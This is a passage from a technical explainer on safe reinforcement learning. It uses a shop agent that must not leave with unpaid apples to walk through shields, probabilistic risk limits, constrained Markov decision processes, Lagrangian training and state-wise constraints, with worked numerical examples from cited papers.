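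A model that leaves out something the shop can do causes the opposite failure, a loophole. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so in the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the agent wins automatically once the environment behaves in a way the model excludes. Every later action then counts as safe. If the till never closes in the model but the real one closes for lunch, the shield stops restricting the agent, which can then walk out with the apple even if the rule is accurate.

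Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that revises its specification when an assumption about the environment fails. Their example is a mine pump that must run after high water and stay off after methane appears. The original model assumed that high water and methane never occur together, but in deployment they did. An ordinary shield that allowed every action when it found no safe one met the requirements in every training run but in no deployment run. The adaptive shield detected the broken assumption, rewrote the specification using a logic-based learning program, and met the requirements every time.

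Success here means meeting the repaired requirements, and the repair had weakened one of them. After high water, the pump now has to run only if there is no methane, which is sensible in a mine. In the shop, the same kind of repair might turn rule 2 into "never leave with unpaid goods while the till is open", which would allow leaving without paying whenever the till is closed.

### Making "eventually" happen

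An owner who wants the agent to pay needs rule 3, but a list of allowed actions for each state cannot enforce it. An agent at the till with an unpaid apple can wait one more step without harm, because it can still pay at the next. If the shield allows "wait" at every step, the agent may never pay. If the shield forbids "wait", it may override an agent that was about to pay anyway. The 2025 review describes this as the problem of intervening prematurely. Safety rules do not have this problem, because any mixture of safe actions is safe.

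A shield can also give a weaker guarantee, which is only that payment remains possible. It would stop the agent from going through a door that locks behind it, just as a drone's shield would stop the drone from draining its battery before reaching its destination. This is enough for an agent that keeps trying random actions, because it will eventually try "pay". The adaptive shields of Georgescu and colleagues give this weaker guarantee. The agent can still satisfy the rule from every state it visits, but the shield does not make it do so.

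Even this is impossible if the environment can prevent payment forever. When Georgescu and colleagues required the pump to clear high water eventually, their software showed that no controller could comply, because methane might never disperse. They had to assume that the mine keeps becoming free of methane for two consecutive steps at a time. Similarly, the shop's shield can guarantee payment only if the till keeps reopening for long enough to pay.

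Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, go further and make the agent act. STARs stands for "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields". A strategy template describes a whole family of successful strategies through three kinds of instruction:

- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take in a given state.
- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often. A rule that the agent must eventually stop shopping would make "take" co-live.
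- Live groups, sets of actions of which the agent must keep taking at least one if it keeps returning to the states where they are available. For rule 3, "walk to the till" and "pay" would belong to live groups in the states where the agent owes money.

The template comes from a game on the graph of possible transitions, and any policy that follows it satisfies the rule. To make a policy follow it, the shield counts how often the agent has used each co-live action and how often it has passed up each live group since last using it. It then adjusts the probability $\mu(a)$ that the policy gives to each action:

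$$\mu''(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe}\\ \mu(a)-\gamma\,n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live}\\ \mu(a)+\gamma\,n_H & \text{if } a \text{ is in live group } H\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $n_a$ and $n_H$ are the counts, and the enforcement parameter $\gamma$ sets how fast the pressure increases. The shield replaces negative values with zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, removes any action with probability at or below a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

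Suppose an agent at the till waits with probability 0.9 and pays with probability 0.1, and let $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.05$. After the agent misses ten chances to pay, the probability of paying is $(0.1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.55$. After 170 missed chances, the probability of waiting falls to 0.05 and the shield removes that option, so the agent must pay. With $\gamma = 1$, this happens after 17. Anand and colleagues prove a general limit for templates that contain only live groups: the number of missed chances never exceeds $(1/\theta - 1)/\gamma$, or 1 if that is larger. In practice, the shield enforces "eventually" through a deadline measured in missed chances instead of minutes, which the designer sets indirectly through $\gamma$ and $\theta$.

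If the method must satisfy the rule on every possible run, the honest shopper again can't take the apple, because the till might stay closed forever. If the method only has to satisfy the rule with probability one, the game can treat the till as random. A till with a fixed chance of reopening at each step will eventually reopen, provided that chance is above zero, so the shopper can take the apple. The designer doesn't need to know the exact chance. Treating the till as random doesn't help in a shop with a closing time, because the agent has only a finite number of tries.

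Anand and colleagues tested STARs on 383 randomly generated grids, in which a robot had learned to collect reward in one region and the shield had to make it keep visiting another. Over 100,000 steps per grid, they compared STARs with a simple method that makes the robot's choices more random. For a similar average reward, STARs produced far more visits to the required region. Raising $\gamma$ increased the visits and reduced the reward, more steeply when the two regions were far apart. They could not compare STARs with the closest earlier shields because those tools were not accessible.

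They also point out that, in settings like these, any policy that gives every action some probability will eventually visit the required region without a shield, though extremely rarely. The experiment therefore measures how promptly the robot complies, which is what a shop owner would care about. In a further demonstration, they used a shield to direct a simulated lunar lander to its landing pad. The lander had already learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the pad. A safety shield could have prevented crashes but would not have directed the lander to the pad. They provide recordings of this demonstration but no success rates.

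### Shielding software in 2026

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding has had little use in reinforcement learning research, mainly because the tools were awkward and the models hard to write. Their Python library, Tempestpy, fits shields into standard training software. The user supplies a model, a safety rule and a limit on acceptable risk. Before training, the library computes the risk of every action in every state, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A wrapper around the environment then works as a pre-shield or a post-shield. The software writes the model automatically for grid worlds from an accompanying collection.

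In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while an opponent patrolled the grid. With the risk limit at zero and the opponent modelled as hostile, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal while avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

If no action meets the limit, Tempestpy's pre-shield allows the least risky ones. Suppose another shopper hands our agent an unpaid apple just before closing, with the till shut and no returns allowed. Every action leads to a violation, so all are equally risky and the shield allows them all, including "leave". *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a stricter approach and verifies that the shield will always have a safe action to offer. In this example the verification would fail, and the designer would have to change the rule or the model before the shop opens.

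Tempestpy still has to list every state of its model, which limits it to small problems. A shop with 30 items, each on the shelf, in the agent's hands or paid for, has about $2 \times 10^{14}$ states. For rule 2, when one payment settles everything, one bit recording whether the agent owes money can replace all these states. But outside the ready-made grid worlds, the user has to find that simplification and write the model.

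## A small permitted chance of harm: the limits of probabilistic shields

Suppose the shop closes at a fixed time and refuses returns. Because any payment might fail, an absolute shield, which permits no chance of a violation, blocks "take" all day. Most owners would accept a small risk to make a sale. They could instead cap the chance that the agent leaves with unpaid goods at a limit $\nu$, such as 1%.

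The risk of a single purchase is easy to calculate. If the agent has $n$ actions left before closing, it uses one to take the apple and has $n-1$ attempts to pay. The terminal declines 2% of payments. If failures are independent, all the attempts fail with probability $0.02^{\,n-1}$, which is 2% with two actions left, 0.04% with three and 0.0008% with four. A 1% limit therefore allows "take" only when at least three actions are left. Enforcing such a limit step by step is much harder when a task contains several risky actions.

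### Judging each action by the risk it adds

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that compares the actions available in a state. Let $\text{val}_s(a)$ be the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves as safely as possible. The "δ-shield" allows $a$ when

$$\delta\cdot \text{val}_s(a)\;\le\;\min_b \text{val}_s(b)$$

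With $\delta=1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, with $\delta=0.5$ it allows up to twice the minimum risk, and with $\delta=0$ it blocks nothing. Jansen and colleagues made the test relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed threshold could block them all. A relative test always leaves the safest action available. In their experiments with Pac-Man and warehouse robots, shielded agents learned better policies than unshielded ones and broke the safety rules less often.

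In the shop, however, this shield is as strict as one that permits no risk. An agent with empty hands can browse until closing with no chance of a violation, so the minimum risk is zero. "Take" carries some risk, however small, so it fails the test for every $\delta$ above zero. An additive version avoids this problem by allowing any action whose risk exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed margin. A plain threshold on the risk from the current state onwards, like the one in Tempestpy, also avoids it.

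None of these tests counts the risks that the agent has already run. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave past risk out to keep the computation tractable, and the shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a violation, and could avoid all further risk at any time by stopping. A shield with a 1% threshold approves every step, but the chance of at least one violation is

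$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

To keep the total near 1%, each step could carry a risk of only about 0.01%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows the same failure in an example with two decisions. At each decision, the agent chooses between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of immediate violation. A final step then carries an unavoidable 10% risk.

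| First action | Second action | Total chance of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 10% |
| Risky | Harmless | 19% |
| Harmless | Risky | 19% |
| Risky | Risky | 27.1% |

At either decision, the risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. A δ-shield with $\delta=0.5$ allows it both times, because half of 19% is less than 10%. Heck and colleagues introduce the example with a 10% limit. Taking both risky actions exceeds that limit by a wide margin, but with these numbers, so does taking just one. The 20% limit in their later calculation is more informative, because the agent may then take either risky action but not both. Whether the shield should allow the risky action at the second decision depends on what the agent did at the first, so the shield needs memory of the agent's earlier actions.

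### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Memory is not enough in general. Heck and colleagues prove this with a model of five states, which translates easily to the shop. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the agent sees the weather only after it arrives. It then takes an apple and either pays, which always works in this example, or steals it. The owner sets a limit of 50%, absurdly high for a shop but convenient for the arithmetic. Consider three policies:

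| Policy | On wet days | On dry days | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-day thief | steals | pays | 50% |
| Dry-day thief | pays | steals | 50% |
| Constant thief | steals | steals | 100% |

A shield is safe if every policy stays within the limit after the shield's corrections. It is maximally permissive if it never changes a policy already within the limit. An ideal shield would have both properties. Theorem 3 in the paper states that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model for which no such shield exists.

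To prove it for the shop, suppose that some shield does have both, and run the constant thief under it. On a wet day, the agent tries to leave with an unpaid apple, and there are two possibilities:

1. The shield interferes. The wet-day thief would have produced exactly the same history and the same attempt, so the shield interferes with that policy too. But the wet-day thief is within the limit, so the shield is not maximally permissive.
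2. The shield does not interfere. To keep the constant thief within the limit, it must then interfere on dry days. But it would interfere with the dry-day thief in the same way, and that policy is also within the limit.

Either way, the shield lacks one of the two properties. The same example works for other limits if the probabilities are changed. For a limit of 1%, the two kinds of weather could each occur on 0.5% of visits, and an unavoidable violation on another 0.5%. Stealing in one kind of weather then brings the total chance of a violation to exactly 1%, and stealing in both brings it to 1.5%.

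The limit applies to everything the policy might do, but a shield receives only one course of events. A faster computer or more memory would not help, because the shield still could not observe what the agent would have done in the other kind of weather. With a limit of zero, the shield does not need this information, since a theft in either kind of weather breaks the limit whatever the agent does in the other. This is why the absolute shields of Alshiekh and colleagues can be both safe and maximally permissive.

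If the agent submitted its whole policy in advance, a plan-level check could distinguish the three policies by calculating the chance of theft under each. But a shield is attractive largely because it doesn't need access to the policy, which may be a neural network that is still changing during training.

### Assuming the best or the worst

Heck and colleagues next consider what a shield can achieve if it makes an assumption about the courses of events it does not observe. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in all of them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has chosen:

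$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)-V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr)$$

Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$, and $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable chance of a violation from the state at that step. $Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the lowest achievable chance after the agent chooses $d_k$. The shield allows a choice as long as the total stays at or below $\nu-V_{\min}(s_0)$, the part of the limit that the safest policy would leave unused. Once that part is used up, the shield allows only the safest actions.

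The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in any situation the shield did not observe. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the most dangerous ones available, and allows risky actions only once this total is large enough to guarantee that the chance of harm stays within the limit.

In the example with two decisions and a limit of 20%, the optimistic shield can allow 10 percentage points of added risk. The risky first action uses 9 of them. The risky second action would add another 8.1, after allowing for the 10% chance that the task has already failed, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield instead blocks the risky first action, because the worst continuation would bring the total risk to 27.1%. A harmless first action lowers that worst case to 19%, so the shield then allows the risky second action.

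On this single line of events, both shields keep the total within 20%. When the weather can vary, the optimistic shield allows theft on wet days because it assumes the agent will pay on dry days, and allows theft on dry days because it assumes the agent will pay on wet days. It therefore never stops an agent that always steals. The pessimistic shield blocks theft in both kinds of weather, so it also blocks the two policies that stay within the limit.

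Between these extremes are what Heck and colleagues call saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed even one more policy. In the shop, one such shield allows theft only on wet days and another only on dry days. A third divides the allowance, letting the agent steal with probability up to $p$ on wet days and up to $1-p$ on dry ones. The limit does not determine which of these the owner should choose.

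| Shield | Guarantees the limit? | When it interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | No | Only when no policy within the limit could have made the same choices so far |
| Pessimistic | Yes | With a risky choice, whenever some policy over the limit could have made the same choices so far |
| Saturated | Yes | As little as a safe shield can, given what it already allows |

Saturated shields always exist, but the paper gives no general way to compute one directly, so Heck and colleagues approach one gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's histories and choices. For each entry, they calculate the worst policy that the shield would permit if it also allowed that choice. If even this policy stays within the limit, they add the choice. The order of the log matters because a useless risky choice near the start can use up the permitted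 risk that a useful later choice would need.

The shield can also be built while the agent is working. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and, if the calculated risk is within the limit, allows it from the next episode on. Allowing it immediately would bring back the weather problem. On a wet day, the shield would add wet-day theft to the allowed choices, which is within the limit by itself, but if the day had been dry it would have added dry-day theft instead. The constant thief could therefore steal whatever the weather, even though the shield was safe after every update.

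### What the shields allowed in practice

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in a small corridor with slippery cells, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery grids. For each they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. These are the results for the greedy agent in the drone grids, with a 20% limit on the chance of reaching a bad state:

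| Shield | Smaller grid: chance of violation | Smaller grid: choices allowed | Larger grid: chance of violation | Larger grid: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all | 91.2% | all |
| Absolute | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Additive δ-shield | 24.0% | nearly all | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | nearly all | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
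| Built during use | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

The pessimistic shield's guarantee is of little use here, since the shield allowed no more than the absolute shield did. The ordinary δ-shield also behaved like the absolute one in every test because, as in the shop, the agent could always avoid all risk. The additive version did not reliably respect the limit. It let nearly everything through in the smaller grid, but in the larger one it stayed within the limit and allowed more than any of the safe shields. A designer could get a good result from it by luck or careful tuning, but would have to measure the outcome to be sure.

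The shields built from logged experience kept within the limit and used much more of the allowed risk. In the corridor, with a 10% limit, the absolute shield allowed only 2% of the greedy agent's choices, while the one built from logs allowed about 20%. But these shields work best when an agent repeats itself. For the random agent in the smaller drone grid, a log of a million steps gave no improvement over the absolute shield, which allowed 72.2% of choices. A version that ignores history and makes one decision per state is quicker to build but often has to be stricter. It reached 81.2% for the random agent with the 20% limit, because it could apply each decision to many histories, but allowed only 23.9% of the greedy agent's choices in the same grid.

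### Storing the remaining allowance

A different solution is to ask the agent for the missing information. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number $q$ to each state, which is the largest chance of a violation still permitted from there. It starts at the overall limit. When the agent chooses an action $a$, it must also assign an allowance $q'(s')$ to every state $s'$ that might come next. The shield accepts the assignment if

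$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\le q\quad\text{and}\quad q'(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{ for every } s'$$

The first condition prevents the agent from allotting more risk, on average, than it has left. In the second, $\beta(s')$ is the lowest achievable risk from $s'$, or a close upper bound on it, so the agent cannot assign an allowance too small to stay within. A state that breaks the rule has $\beta=1$.

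In the example with two decisions, the agent starts with a permitted chance of harm of $q=0.2$. If its first action is the risky one, then $0.1\times1+0.9\,q'\le0.2$, which leaves at most 0.111 for the second decision. A risky second action would need 0.19, so the shield blocks it. After a harmless first action, the agent still has 0.2, which is enough for the risky second action.

The method also handles the weather example. Before the agent knows whether it will rain, it can assign an allowance of 1 to wet days and 0 to dry days, or the reverse, because either averages to 0.5. It cannot assign 1 to both, which would average to 1. The method therefore permits either part-time thief but blocks the constant thief. This is compatible with Theorem 3, which covers shields that receive only the history and the agent's current choice. Here the agent also commits to limits on events that may never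 happen, which amounts to submitting a small part of its plan for approval.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy learned under this shield respects the limit. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies within the limit. They tested the shield in six simulated environments, including a bridge over lava and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, with permitted risks between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment and earned more reward than two standard methods that restrict expected cost. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly on the bridge, where the direct route was too dangerous and it had to find a longer one.

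The shield needs the relevant probabilities, such as the terminal's decline rate, but an owner may have only a rough estimate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to ranges of probabilities learned from data. Under mild assumptions, its shield allows exactly those policies that stay within the limit for every probability in the range. In experiments, the shield kept the agent safe, and rewards improved as more data narrowed the ranges. An earlier shield that relied on single estimates could let the agent exceed the limit.

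Caution about uncertain probabilities can itself cause paralysis. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, the risk of an action is somewhere between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that might show that the true risk is 12%. An optimistic shield would let the agent take the action and collect the data, but the agent may exceed the limit while it learns.

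### Giving each step a share

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, avoid the need for the agent to assign allowances. They give each step $t$ a share $\epsilon_t$ of the total permitted risk $\epsilon$, with

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\epsilon_t\le\epsilon$$

The system trains two policies, one for the task and a backup solely for safety. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield calculates the chance of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup. If the chance is below $\epsilon_t$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup chooses the action.

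The guarantee follows from the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are not independent. We assign each violation to the last action the shield approved before it. After the approval at step $t$, the chance of a violation before the next approval is below $\epsilon_t$, since only the backup acts in between. These chances add up to at most $\epsilon$.

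Any risk the backup takes before the shield first approves an action also counts toward the total, but the published proof leaves it out. Suppose the total limit is 1%, the first two steps have shares of 0.5% each, and the first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.9%. The shield rejects the task policy's first action, but the backup takes the same 0.9% risk. At the second step, the shield may still approve an action with a risk of 0.49%, which brings the total to almost 1.4%. The guarantee holds if the backup can start without risk, as it can in the shop by leaving the apples on the shelf.

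The union bound is inaccurate for large risks. For 100 independent steps at 1% each, it gives 100% when the true figure is 63%, though at 0.01% each it gives 1%, which is almost exact. A more practical drawback is that fixed shares go to waste on steps that need no risk. If the shop's agent has a 1% limit over a 100-step episode, each step's equal share is 0.01%. With three actions left before closing, "take" carries a risk of 0.04%, so the shield blocks it, even if the agent has taken no risk all day. A shield that keeps track of the remaining allowance would permit it.

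Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that splitting the permitted risk equally is usually too conservative. They suggest carrying unused risk forward by subtracting only each step's immediate risk and adjusting the remainder to account for the agent having survived. Subtracting the whole future risk at each step would count the same danger repeatedly.

Despite its cruder accounting, RECREG earned more reward than the method with stored allowances in all four environments where Goodall and Belardinelli, who had also worked on the earlier method, compared them:

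| Environment | Required chance of safety | RECREG: reward | RECREG: safety | Stored allowance: reward | Stored allowance: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 |
| Colour bomb grid | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one environment, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to measurement error. They say the rewards differed because the learning problems differed in size. An agent that must choose an allowance for every possible next state has many more options to explore, so it may fail to find the best policy even though the shield permits it.

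Both methods had the true probabilities in that comparison. RECREG can also estimate them, or estimate the risk of each action directly, but its guarantee then depends on having enough data. In a larger test, a version with a learned model of the environment played Seaquest, where the submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, a deadline like the shop's "pay within ten steps of taking". This version scored higher than the other methods tested and rarely missed the deadline.

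All these limits apply to a single episode, and each new episode starts with the full allowance. If the shop's agent makes 100 independent visits and uses its full 1% each time, the chance of at least one theft is again 63%. The owner therefore has to decide whether the limit is for one visit or for the whole year.

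## A limit on the total or on every step: constrained Markov decision processes

A limit on the probability of harm treats every violation alike. Leaving with one unpaid apple counts the same as leaving with a full trolley. An owner who wants finer distinctions can put a cost on each step and limit the total. The usual framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function $C$ to the reward function $R$ of an ordinary process. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, state the problem as finding the policy $\pi$ that solves

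$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

with

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. Shop visits are short, so the shop examples here set $\gamma$ to 1. The limit $d$ applies to the total cost of a task, but the expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages that total over all possible outcomes, so an individual visit can exceed $d$.

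### What a limit on unpaid moments permits

Suppose the owner charges 1 for every step that ends with the agent owing money, and the visit ends when the agent goes out of the door. If payments always succeed, four kinds of visit have these totals:

| Visit | Total cost |
|---|---|
| browse, leave | 0 |
| take, pay, leave | 1 |
| take, leave | 2 |
| take, browse ten times, pay, leave | 11 |

Theft costs less than a slow honest purchase, because the thief doesn't linger. No limit on this total can allow the last visit and forbid the third. And since the limit applies to an average, the agent can also mix different kinds of visit:

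| Limit $d$ | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never take anything, as under rule 1 ("never hold unpaid goods") |
| 0.5 | Buy promptly on half of its visits, or steal on a quarter of them |
| 1 | Buy promptly on every visit, or steal on half of them |
| 2 | Steal on every visit |
| 11 | Buy slowly on every visit, or do anything cheaper |

Only a limit of zero is guaranteed to hold on every visit, because non-negative totals average zero only if each total is zero. A limit of 1 is slightly too tight for the honest shopper if the terminal declines 2% of payments. A purchase then takes about 1.02 unpaid moments on average, so the agent may shop on only 98% of its visits and must choose at random when to buy nothing.

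The reward determines which of the permitted policies the agent learns. If an apple is worth 3 to the agent and costs 2, a purchase earns 1 and a theft earns 3. With $d=1$, buying on every visit earns 1 on average. Stealing on every second visit and taking nothing on the others earns 1.5, so it is the best policy within the limit.

The owner could raise the cost of stepping outside with unpaid goods from 1 to 100, which brings the total cost of a theft to 101. With $d=1$, the agent now buys its apple every time. But if the owner sets $d=2$ to allow for a short queue at the till, and there is no queue, the best policy steals on 1% of visits, since $0.99\times1+0.01\times101=2$. The average cost stays within the limit, although each theft costs more than 50 times the limit.

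### Training with a price on violations

Many learning methods turn the limit into a price. They introduce a number $\lambda\ge0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and solve

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\; J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy for the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The algorithm then measures the cost of the new policy and adjusts the price, with a step size $\alpha$:

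$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\}$$

The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare. Take the first set of shop costs, where a theft costs 2, with $d=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, and assume that the agent finds the best policy after each adjustment:

| $\lambda$ | Value of buying, $1-\lambda$ | Value of stealing, $3-2\lambda$ | Value of taking nothing | What the agent does |
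|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | steals |
| 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | steals |
| 1.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | takes nothing |

From there the penalty alternates between 1.4 and 1.6, and the agent alternates between stealing on every visit and taking nothing. Averaged over training, it steals on half its visits and so meets the limit, but neither policy is itself the required mixture.

If a theft costs 101, the first adjustment raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 20. The agent then takes nothing for about 95 adjustments, until $\lambda$ has fallen to 1 and buying is worthwhile again. After that it buys on every visit and $\lambda$ stays at 1. Real learners change their policies gradually, so their swings are less abrupt, but the pattern is well known. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the multiplier's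 delayed response to policy changes. The penalty is first too small and then too large, so training alternates between violations and excessive caution.

### Limits that depend on what might have happened

Even a perfectly trained policy can behave oddly under an average limit. In 1996 Haviv published an example in which an agent must give up a good option because of an event that can no longer occur. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse it in detail. The rule is that the agent may spend at most 0.125 of its time, in expectation, in "bad" states. It starts in state $x$, and chance decides what happens next:

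- With probability 0.5 it enters chain 1, a group of states it can never leave. There it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states.
- With probability 0.5 it reaches state $y$ and has a choice. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, which pays \$10 a step. Action $b$ leads to chain 3, which pays \$20 a step, with 0.1 of the time in bad states.

Choosing $b$ gives an overall share of $0.5\,(0.2+0.1)=0.15$, which is above the limit, so the agent has to choose $a$. But an agent that started at $y$ would choose $b$, because 0.1 is within the limit and the reward is double. So only one of the two agents may take the better option, even though both are in the same state with the same future.

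Haviv objected that this breaks Bellman's principle, which most planning methods for Markov decision processes rely on. The principle holds that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any state the plan reaches, and it lets a planner work backwards from the end of a task. A shop chain could run into the same problem if it sent its agent to one of two branches at random. At the first branch, the queues are so long that the agent owes money 20% of the time whatever it does. At the second, the agent could do its best work while owing money 10% of the time, but the limit rules this out because of the queues at the first branch, even when the agent was not sent there.

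Chong and colleagues add an example with the opposite fault, which they call "squander or save". A person may win a lottery, and then decides how freely to spend. The rule limits the chance of going broke to 0.3. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a version with a 10% chance of winning and these values:

| Lottery | Choice | Enjoyment | Chance of going broke |
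|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | Squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | Save | 10 | 0.2 |

A plan to save after losing and squander after winning has an overall risk of $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$. It complies with the rule, and its average enjoyment is 14, compared with 12 for saving in both cases. So a rule meant to keep ruin unlikely allows the winner to choose certain ruin, because winning is rare.

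Chong and colleagues reply to Haviv that Bellman's principle survives if the limit changes along the way. Let $p$ be the probability of reaching state $y$, and $c$ the average cost in the cases where the agent ends up elsewhere. Under their conditions for optimality, the original plan is still optimal from $y$ under what one can call the residual limit:

$$d_y=\frac{d-(1-p)\,c}{p}$$

In Haviv's example this is $(0.125-0.5\times0.2)/0.5=0.05$. Chain 1 uses more than its share of the allowance, which leaves too little for action $b$. For the lottery winner it is $(0.3-0.9\times0.2)/0.1=1.2$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this limit does not restrict the winner.

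Chow and Pavone build the same idea into the planning method. They make the remaining limit part of the state, much as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues later did with the permitted chance of a violation. Before the draw, the planner assigns one limit to winning and another to losing, and their weighted average may not exceed 0.3. The resulting plan is time-consistent, which means that an agent that solves the problem again later, with the limit it has left, has no reason to change its plan.

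Time consistency keeps the agent to its plan, but the plan can still let the winner squander, which is the loophole. Chow and Pavone report that the best time-consistent plan is to save in both cases, but a better one is possible with their numbers. Limits of 1 for winning and 0.2 for losing have an average of 0.28, which is permitted, and give the enjoyment of 14.

Chong and colleagues take a stronger requirement from the optimisation researcher Shapiro, that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. Haviv's proposal meets this requirement by applying the limit to every possible course of events separately, so the lottery winner has to save. But Haviv's own example then has no solution, because half the time the agent lands in chain 1, where the share of 0.2 breaks the limit whatever the agent does.

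Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions control. In Haviv's example, chains 2 and 3 would each have their own limit, and chain 1 would have none. Action $b$ then complies from either starting point, but the overall share of time in bad states is again 0.15, which the original limit was meant to prevent. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If 0.125 is a standard of conduct, bad luck elsewhere should not restrict the agent at $y$. If it is a ceiling on total damage, such as the amount an insurer will cover, then damage in chain 1 leaves less room for damage elsewhere, and forbidding $b$ is correct.

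### A limit at every step

A state-wise constraint removes the averaging. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, a state-wise constrained process requires every transition to satisfy

$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w$$

Their example is a robot that holds a glass and may release it only over a stable surface. If the robot drops the glass even once, a low average cost does not make up for it.

In the shop, the effect depends on what the owner counts as a cost. A cost of 1 for owing money, with $w=0$, gives rule 1, under which nobody can buy anything. A cost of 1 for being outside and owing money, with $w=0$, gives rule 2 ("never leave with unpaid goods"), which allows the honest purchase. The owner could instead set the cost to the number of apples the agent owes for and choose $w=3$. The agent may then carry up to three unpaid apples for any length of time. This limits the size of a transient violation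 but not its duration, whereas a limit on the total number of unpaid moments restricts duration.

One constraint for every step of a long task is expensive to compute with. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace them all with one constraint on the highest cost of the task. Standard methods handle sums, not maxima, so the paper turns the maximum into a sum. The algorithm keeps a record $M_t$ of the highest cost so far and counts only increases over it:

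$$D_t=\max\{C_t-M_t,\,0\}$$

With the number of apples owed as the cost, a visit might go like this:

| Action | Apples owed, $C_t$ | Highest before this step, $M_t$ | Increase, $D_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| take two | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| browse | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| pay | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| take one | 1 | 3 | 0 |

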